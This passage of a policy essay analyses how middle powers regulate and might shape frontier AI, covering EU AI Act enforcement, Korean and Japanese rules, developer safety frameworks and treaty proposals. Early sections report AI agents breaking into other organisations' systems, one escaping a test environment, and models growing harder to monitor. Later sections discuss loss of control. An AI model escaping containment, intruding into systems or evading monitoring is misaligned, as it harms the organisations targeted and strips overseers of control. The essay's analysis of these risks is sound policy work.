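The weakest part of the system is that developers do most of the checking themselves. The law doesn't require an outside tester, so the AI Office has to judge developers largely on their own accounts unless it uses its power to evaluate their models.

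### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet would be more than €9 billion.

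A recall could work well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would be much less effective for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent out requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions.

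The first hard case came in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman mentioned the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases". The AI Office asked both companies about the incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough.

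Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers what happened. One difficulty may be that the act applies to models on the EU market, while the OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment. If the act doesn't cover models before release, the EU has little power over developers when they could first lose control of a model.

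By late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or an order to change a model.

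Four months is too short to call this a failure. The Commission's first cases under its law on large online platforms also produced no fines in their first year. A staff shortage is a more serious worry. Christoph cites a report from the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups have also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their compute and test results.

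In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht expects politics to limit regulation, because an American developer can call on the US government to help it avoid a rule that becomes too burdensome. The AI Office's questions haven't tested this prediction, since answering them burdens a developer far less than delaying a model would.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's guidance

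South Korea is the only country in Schwab and colleagues' study that has written its own binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. France and Germany have such duties only through the EU. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed before the government's current model programmes began, requires AI companies to assess and manage risks. A decree from January 2026 sets the threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 operations used in training, ten times the EU's threshold.

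Under the Korean decree, a model falls into the top tier only if it crosses a compute threshold, is state of the art and poses a sufficiently severe risk, so the tier excludes some models that the EU treats as risky. If a team in the Korean government's model contest used six months of its promised compute on one model and sold it in Europe, EU law would presume that the model carried systemic risk, but Korea's top tier would not cover it. A model from the government's planned frontier programme could cross the Korean threshold, and the government would then be regulating a model it had funded.

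The act has two other gaps. It lists risks to infrastructure, public health, rights and financial stability, but not loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. It also does not create a way to report serious incidents. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a rule for developers above the compute threshold that might partly fix this.

Japan's 2025 AI promotion act has no penalties. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rule on general-purpose models, but they found 25 non-binding provisions. Some of the most demanding are in a June 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, which calls for checks before release and again after a major update. The guideline applies only to companies that sell to the state.

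Guidance may have more force in Japan than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". That could well be true of Sony or NEC, which have dealt with the same ministries for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less reason to treat Japanese guidance as an order.

### Do EU rules change models elsewhere?

For catastrophic risk, EU rules matter most if they change the models that everyone uses. Supporters hope for a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply strict EU rules worldwide because a second version of the product would be expensive. This happened with the EU's privacy law. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and then had little reason to run laxer ones for other customers.

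According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph doubts that AI will follow the same path, because a developer can sell one model everywhere and vary the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and other customers a much shorter disclosure. This costs little because the developer has already paid for the training. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if EU rules eventually require changes to the model itself.

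Schwab and colleagues also cite an opposing argument by Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, a research group. Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the EU's Code would tend to follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model rather than to products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive. Leicht also considers separate models infeasible, and so regards rules for entering the EU market as, in practice, rules on development.

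Both arguments can be right about different safeguards. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, people in Brazil get the same refusals as people in Belgium. But a filter that screens questions and answers runs alongside the model, so the developer can switch it off outside Europe. Protecting the weights against theft helps everyone, since thieves could use a stolen copy anywhere. What a developer learns from a pre-release test applies in every market, but a developer that gets a bad result could delay only the European launch.

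No developer is known to have trained a model differently because of the AI Act. Such a change would be hard to spot, because companies already had safety policies and California's law on frontier models requires some of the same things. Leicht is unsure how much the EU rules add to the Californian ones. A Brussels effect on frontier models is plausible but has not yet been shown.

Other governments have not copied much of the law either. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the main imitator and says that Canada and Brazil are drafting similar frameworks. Schwab and colleagues found that countries have borrowed the EU's category of high-risk uses, but that none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name.

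### What seven developers have promised and published

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised to halt models that posed extreme risks. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to follow, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

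Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names Cohere, G42 and Naver among twelve companies with published policies. METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories that had not published one.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework | Has released open weights |
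|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | yes | no, according to METR | yes, including Medium 3.5 |
| Cohere (Canada) | yes | yes | yes, including Command A |
| G42 (UAE) | yes | yes | yes, K2 Think |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | yes | no, according to METR | yes, the Falcon models |
| Naver (South Korea) | yes | yes | yes, smaller models |
| LG (South Korea) | no | none known | yes |
| Upstage (South Korea) | no | none known | yes |

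METR's tracker has no date, so Mistral or the Emirati institute may have published a framework since. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework if one of its models is in the systemic-risk class. Large 3 is quite possibly in that class, given the compute Mistral had for training it, so Mistral could have a framework that outsiders cannot read.

A published framework is only modest evidence of safety. METR stresses that listing a document doesn't mean endorsing its substance, and a developer can write a good policy and ignore it. Test results would be more informative, but none of the seven developers is known to have published results on, for example, how much its models help with making biological weapons. The South Korean ministry praised LG's risk management without giving detailed scores.

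Outside testers have looked most closely at Mistral, and the results are poor. In May 2025 an American AI security company reported on two Mistral models that accept images as well as text. According to Euronews, one or both gave detailed suggestions for persuading a minor to meet for sex and for making the nerve agent VX last longer in the environment. The test shows that the safeguards were weak, but not that the chemistry would have worked. Mistral has released newer models since.

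Mistral also does badly on transparency. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave it zero for explaining how it acquires training data, because the company declines to discuss its datasets. Its silence makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it removed dangerous material before training. Comparable outside ratings of the other six are scarce, so Mistral's record may look worse partly because more people have examined it.

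### Do their open models add danger?

All seven developers have released open-weight models, but the added danger depends on what a criminal could have used instead. Chinese developers already publish stronger models, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, so a person planning a cyberattack has little reason to choose a weaker French or Korean one.

Weak safeguards, like those the testers found at Mistral, matter mainly for people who can't remove safeguards themselves or find an altered copy online. That group probably includes some dangerous people, but few who could carry out a mass-casualty attack. K2 Think adds even less risk, because the Qwen model it is built on was already public.

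The current models therefore seem to add little catastrophic risk, though this conclusion is based on general capability scores and a few hacking tests. No known published test compares the Korean, French and Chinese open models on biological weapons, and a model with a mediocre overall score could be unusually good at one dangerous task. The most obvious candidate for such a model is the cybersecurity model that Naver Cloud is building for the South Korean government. If Naver published the model's weights, a comparison based on general ability could badly understate the danger.

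The comparison also depends on Chinese developers continuing to release their models' weights. If the Chinese government told them to stop, a French or South Korean laboratory that kept improving could eventually release the strongest open model available to criminals. Any agreement to withhold dangerous weights would therefore need to include France and South Korea as well as China and the United States, even though French and South Korean models add little danger today.

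## Proposals for middle powers to slow or shape the race

Binding laws have so far required little of frontier developers beyond testing their own models and answering questions. Some writers want middle powers to use stronger tools, including chip exports, sanctions and alliances, but they disagree about the goal. The London AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI want a coalition that stops anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. Davidson, of the research group Forethought, would have middle powers let the United States build it and bargain for access and protection. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, wants safety advocates to stop trying to steer American and Chinese development from outside and instead help middle powers become more resilient.

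### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI reason as follows:

1. Once AI can do most AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves fastest. The leader's advantage then grows until nobody can resist it.
2. If nobody intervenes, one state will dominate the rest, humans will lose control of the AI, or a state that sees itself losing will attack the leader and start a major war.
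3. Middle powers can't win this race, and no single one of them can stop it.
4. They should therefore stop it together.

Many allies have in effect chosen another response, which is to back one superpower and hope for the best. The two groups call this the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if that superpower wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war and then respects the independence of an ally it no longer needs. If, for illustration, each of these had an independent 70% chance, the ally would come out well only 24% of the time, so the wager can be a bad one even when each condition is likely to be met.

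The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Conjecture and ControlAI acknowledge that the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI automates its own research. In that case, relying on an ally would look less desperate.

Members of the coalition would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research outside an agreed inspection system, the penalties would rise from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would agree on the red lines in advance and impose each penalty jointly. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to strike first in self-defence.

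The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population, so nobody would have to confront a superpower while the coalition was still tiny. The population condition is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada produce more than a quarter of world GDP at market exchange rates but have about 9% of the world's people. India could close the gap by joining. Without India, the coalition would need something like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil combined. The countries with the most control over the chip supply chain therefore couldn't bring the agreement into effect by themselves.

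### Defection, retaliation and the cost of an embargo

Leicht praises the proposal for being honest about what it would take, but says it requires total commitment, leaves members no way to back out, and greatly rewards defection. A supplier that kept selling while the others stopped could charge almost any price. Washington could also approach members separately, offering one lower tariffs and threatening to withdraw military protection from another. Taiwan would be especially exposed, since it relies on American weapons to deter China.

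The proposal's defenders answer that the coalition could punish defectors heavily, although they concede the first version doesn't deal with this. They also expect leaders to be hard to bribe once those leaders believe even the best outcome of the race is permanent American domination. Few leaders seem to believe this yet. Gabriel Alfour, who co-wrote the proposal, has called it "quite unconceivable right now" for one country to act alone and lead the others.

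An embargo would also slow the leaders less than the suppliers' market shares suggest, because the United States would keep the chips it already has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Developers with no new chips could therefore still do the equivalent of three times as much after a year, compared with about seven and a half times as much if their compute keeps doubling every nine months. An embargo would slow progress substantially but not stop it, and this calculation overstates the effect by assuming that all chip production stops at once.

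Suppliers could slow the race this way only for a limited time. Conjecture and ControlAI themselves expect the superpowers to build domestic supply chains within a handful of years. Meanwhile, the suppliers would lose their best customers, and Leicht calls such a use of the chip supply chain "economically suicidal". A delay of a few years could still be very valuable if governments used it to negotiate limits, but voters in the supplier countries would bear the economic losses long before anyone knew whether the talks would succeed.

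Sanctions may also come too late to work. Conjecture and ControlAI acknowledge that a superpower that believes superintelligence is close may accept enormous economic losses for a chance of total victory. Sanctions would work best while the danger still looks distant, but that is also when governments have the least reason to impose them.

### Threats that could start a war

The right to strike first is the most dangerous part of the proposal. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would now accept that a training run in Texas is an armed attack. An American president, however, would very probably treat a strike on a data centre as an armed attack.

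*Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines deterrence between major powers through threats of sabotage and, as a last resort, missile strikes. The one real attraction it finds is that both sides slow down instead of speeding up. But it considers a permanent halt implausible and warns that a state trying to uphold its threat could fire missiles at a data centre and risk nuclear escalation.

Middle powers would find it even harder to make such a threat believable. In earlier work, Conjecture and ControlAI noted that nuclear red lines around AI research would be vague, because nobody can say exactly when research becomes intolerable, and would leave no smaller step to take first. Britain's case is especially awkward because it draws its nuclear missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy.

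Supporters can reply that the danger of war exists anyway, because a superpower that is losing the race may attack the leader. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian group that wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence, defends its own plan in a similar way. MIRI's *Summary* says the treaty gives frightened states alternatives to a pre-emptive attack, such as inspections and a way to settle disputes. This is a good argument for inspections and for announcing penalties in advance, but a much weaker one for a coalition's threat to use force against a far stronger state. The coalition could adopt the trade measures without making that threat.

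### Chips in exchange for access

Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence, probably on American soil, after which the United States might produce, for example, 99% of world GDP. But the contest with China is close enough that the United States needs its allies' chips and diplomatic support. Davidson wants the allies to insist on something in return while they are still needed, namely access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

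Allies could build secure data centres for frontier developers in return for guaranteed access to their AI, or buy large stakes in the companies once they are listed on the stock market. They could also use AI so widely that cutting them off would hurt the developers. Davidson hopes that access alone might keep middle powers prosperous, because most of the factories, skilled workers and trusted brands that turn AI into useful products are outside the United States, and competition between AI companies could keep prices low. Davidson doesn't recommend that middle powers train their own frontier models, because catching up seems very hard, so the plan adds no new competitor to the race.

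The weakest point of Davidson's proposed bargain is the threat to supply China if Washington refuses access. Middle powers have to be willing to do this, and Washington has to believe that they would. Davidson names Taiwan among the countries the plan is for, but Taiwan could hardly supply a government that claims its territory. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence, and ASML relies on American parts. Davidson admits that selling chips to China instead of the United States is far outside what politicians would now consider, but expects this to change as they grasp what powerful AI means for national security.

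The plan also does little to slow anyone down. If the threat works, the leader keeps getting chips. If the allies carry out the threat, they strengthen the runner-up, which makes disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

A later version of the bargain includes "kill switches", which would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement. It is hard to see why Washington would agree to this while it was ahead, and an ally that used a switch could end up at war.

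### Can a superpower tie its own hands?

Middle powers may lose their bargaining power once the United States has superintelligence and no longer needs anyone else's chips. In Davidson's second stage, they therefore demand a pause or slowdown. Because a pause can't last forever, they also demand that the superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. On an optimistic view, Americans would give up little by agreeing, since they could still become as rich as they liked.

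But the promise binds the United States only if no future government can break it. American officials would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one that obeyed them. Davidson says this arrangement may look insane to Americans, and compares verifying it to predicting who would win a civil war. Davidson thinks a gradual handover with no clear point of no return is more realistic.

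*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses milder commitments the United States could make to reassure rivals that fear its lead, such as writing respect for sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Washington could reverse such a commitment later, which would make it easier to accept but less reassuring to allies.

A superintelligence that nobody can retrain or switch off would also put everyone at risk, because people could not correct it if it turned out to be misaligned. Protecting against American domination in this way would therefore increase the risk of losing control altogether. Davidson's more modest demands, such as seeing the specifications of models that the US government uses, don't have this problem.

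### Would stronger middle powers be good for the world?

Davidson, who lives in Britain and admits to being biased, lists arguments for and against strengthening middle powers. If one country dominated the world and its political system failed, the failure would be global. Stronger middle powers would preserve more democracies and more ways of organising society, and might press the superpowers to slow down. They would also have an interest in the United States staying democratic and having several AI companies that compete for foreign customers.

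The arguments against are just as serious. More independent powers could mean more wars. They might push one another into racing, or into handing power to misaligned AI because a rival had done so. Biological weapons and other technologies that favour the attacker would also be harder to control. Finally, Davidson's plan requires governments to start taking superintelligence seriously, which could make it arrive sooner.

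Davidson wants governments to understand how much frontier AI matters and still decide not to build it, but governments that understand its importance may decide to build it. South Korea's reaction to Claude Mythos helped prompt its frontier programme, which gives some support to this worry.

### Leicht's case for giving up on outside pressure

Leicht thinks safety advocates have misjudged what middle powers can do, and makes claims about effectiveness, harm and better uses of the same effort.

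Leicht argues that outside pressure fails because rules like the EU's privacy law succeed only when they attract little attention. Officials settle the details quietly, companies adapt, and the rules become hard to remove. AI is now too prominent for this to work, and Leicht thinks no American government of either party would let another country dictate its AI policy.

The attempt also does harm. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of wanting to import European rules. In middle powers, ministers distrust advisers who would use the country's scarce bargaining power on a global mission. Leicht complains that advocates have even hesitated to support European computing sites and frontier models because they might add another competitor to the race.

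Leicht would have the same people work on defence against misuse, since criminals may well target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare. They could also help with economic policy, because a middle power may see both jobs and tax revenue move abroad, while the United States can tax its AI companies and support workers who lose their jobs. Better national strategies could make war less likely too, because a sudden and uneven spread of AI might tempt governments to attack while they have an advantage.

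The evidence only partly supports the first claim. No foreign law has visibly changed how an American developer trains a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic did fix safeguards after British tests. Middle powers have had some influence on safety, though mostly through changes that placed little burden on developers. Leicht's claim about harm is plausible, but it rests on political judgement rather than polls or documented cases of policies that failed for that reason.

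More importantly, resilience doesn't address loss of control. Better vaccines and safer computer networks would help against criminals, but might do little against a superintelligence. MIRI's researchers argue that some AI-enabled weapons will be too hard to defend against, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage at first. Leicht can fairly answer that a doomed campaign to prevent superintelligence wouldn't help either, and that resilience would at least save lives in less extreme cases.

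Leicht also does not think that middle powers have to stay weak. A group of them that first became strong in its own interest might later influence AI development as a third centre of power. This plan is reasonable if superintelligence is decades away, but the group may become strong too late if it is only a few years away.

In June 2026 Leicht estimated that the most ambitious version, an allied frontier model, would cost about $500 billion over four years and use about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, these chips would equal about a sixth of the world's AI compute in July 2026. Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay and, much like Davidson, prefers that allies build data centres for American companies in return for equal access.

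To obtain the chips despite American objections, the project's members would have to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips. Leicht therefore accepts that middle powers have leverage over Washington, and objects mainly to using it for a global cause rather than a national one. Leicht's use of that leverage could be worse for catastrophic risk, since success would add a well-funded competitor at the frontier.

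### A deal led by the United States and China

MIRI's draft treaty begins with the United States and China, which the coalition proposal leaves until last. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could make new decisions only if both agreed. Either could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The Council could later admit states with particular leverage over AI, so the Netherlands and South Korea would have a case for a seat. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council would decide whether to adopt them.

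The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Clusters of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored buildings. Countries could keep using existing models, and the treaty would exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

These limits would end nearly every national programme for general-purpose models. Training the UAE's Falcon 180B, a 2023 model, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. The chips promised to each South Korean team could perform 12 to 24 times the limit in six months. Just two of the Rubin chips that Japan and South Korea plan to buy would count as a cluster that needs monitoring. Noetra's factory robots might qualify for an exception, but the general language model it plans to build first probably wouldn't. Middle powers would give up their hopes of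 independence and be bound by rules that Washington and Beijing control.

Under MIRI's proposal, the same training limit would apply to OpenAI and DeepSeek. Members would get access to shared computing power for beneficial uses, and wealthier countries would help pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips, and member states would ban their AI services. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

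MIRI's proposed pause depends on middle powers mainly because a pause by the United States and China alone wouldn't last. MIRI estimates that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably reach today's frontier within a couple of years. The two countries could also place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if either side withdrew from the pause. A host like the UAE would then help restrain the two leaders instead of speeding them up.

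Other strategies for middle powers could make this kind of deal harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if AI development were spread more evenly, a deal would have to satisfy more governments, and that the two leaders couldn't count on less loyal allies to go along with it. Leicht's allied model would spread development more evenly, and Davidson's opening to China could make allies less loyal.

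William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, doubts that any such treaty could work. In *The Future of Multilateralism*, Hague (2026) says enforcement would be "virtually impossible" because inspectors, who can count warheads, couldn't know whether a government had a forbidden AI programme. He prefers shared norms and stronger middle powers. MIRI replies that satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and waste heat of a large data centre, and that inspectors can follow chips from a handful of factories.

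MIRI's argument is more convincing than Hague's for today's largest training runs. But if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a run that needs 90,000 chips now will need about 10,000 in two years. MIRI would therefore restrict AI research as well, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Hague's doubts apply much more strongly to research, because a few scientists can develop a new idea without producing the waste heat that lets satellites detect large training runs.

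MIRI acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for its treaty didn't exist. It sketched a gradual path that starts with joint declarations, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The American and Chinese governments have since announced a channel for AI incidents, but neither is known to have promised the other notice of a training run. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from outside MIRI for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries, under which reaching superintelligence would take many years, maybe a decade, instead of one.

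### What Ireland did, and what Britain and France kept

Supporters of middle-power action can point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that nuclear powers stop supplying nuclear weapons to other countries and that those countries not develop their own. The US State Department called the idea "potentially dangerous", according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. NATO governments feared the proposal would prevent them from sharing American weapons.

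Aiken withdrew most of the text and put one paragraph about the danger to a vote. It passed 37 to 0, with 44 abstentions, as the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* recounts. He raised the issue again every year, and after John F. Kennedy became president, Washington overcame its allies' objections. The General Assembly adopted Ireland's resolution unanimously on 4 December 1961. The major powers then took seven years to negotiate the treaty, according to the Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*. Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* says that Ireland was the first to sign.

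Ireland had no nuclear weapons, no nuclear industry and nothing the superpowers needed, so its success is evidence that weak countries can shape international agreements. But Aiken succeeded through persistence and careful drafting, not threats. The Irish left the detailed bargaining to the nuclear powers, and Aiken regarded the will of the superpowers as "of paramount importance". His example is much more encouraging for middle powers that want to prepare a text for Washington and Beijing than for a coalition that wants to coerce them.

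The treaty also suited the countries that already had the bomb, because it barred others from getting one while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept theirs. France built its own arsenal and joined only in 1992, and both France and Britain still have nuclear weapons. A close AI equivalent would let American and Chinese developers keep their frontier models while forbidding South Korea, France or Japan to build any. The coalition proposal and MIRI's treaty would be harder to achieve, because the American and Chinese developers would have to stop too.

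Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, believes that the leaders have good reason to do so, because no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control (Browne 2026). This argument is convincing if leaders expect to lose control of superintelligence, but a president who expects to control it will want to develop it.

Efforts to enforce nuclear non-proliferation have had mixed results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built weapons. North Korea withdrew from the treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite sanctions. MIRI acknowledges these failures and argues that an AI treaty has to be stricter, since a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

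The precedents MIRI cites for using force include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, powerful countries attacked a much weaker one. These precedents show that the United States and China could probably enforce a treaty against a middle power, but none involves middle powers enforcing one against a superpower.

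### What the British public says it wants

A government that tried any of these proposals would need voters' support, and polling in Britain suggests that many voters would be receptive. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 73% of respondents to a YouGov poll favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, and 74% wanted to make the country's AI safety institute a regulator. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* gives the sample as 2,344 adults and reports that 60% supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" models and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

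The ban may have attracted 13 points less support because someone can oppose the "quick" development of superintelligence and still want it developed slowly. ControlAI, which commissioned the poll, also campaigns for strict limits, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. But Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a separate survey of 2,911 British adults in December 2025, also found that the public was worried about AI and wanted it controlled.

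At least in Britain, these results weaken Leicht's suggestion that a safety campaign has to work against the national mood. They don't show that voters would accept the economic costs of one, because the reported questions are about rules for developers and don't mention lost exports or American tariffs. They also don't show whether people would rather depend on the United States, depend on China or pay for a British model. Opinion could be quite different in South Korea or the Netherlands, where a chip embargo would threaten some of the country's most valuable companies.
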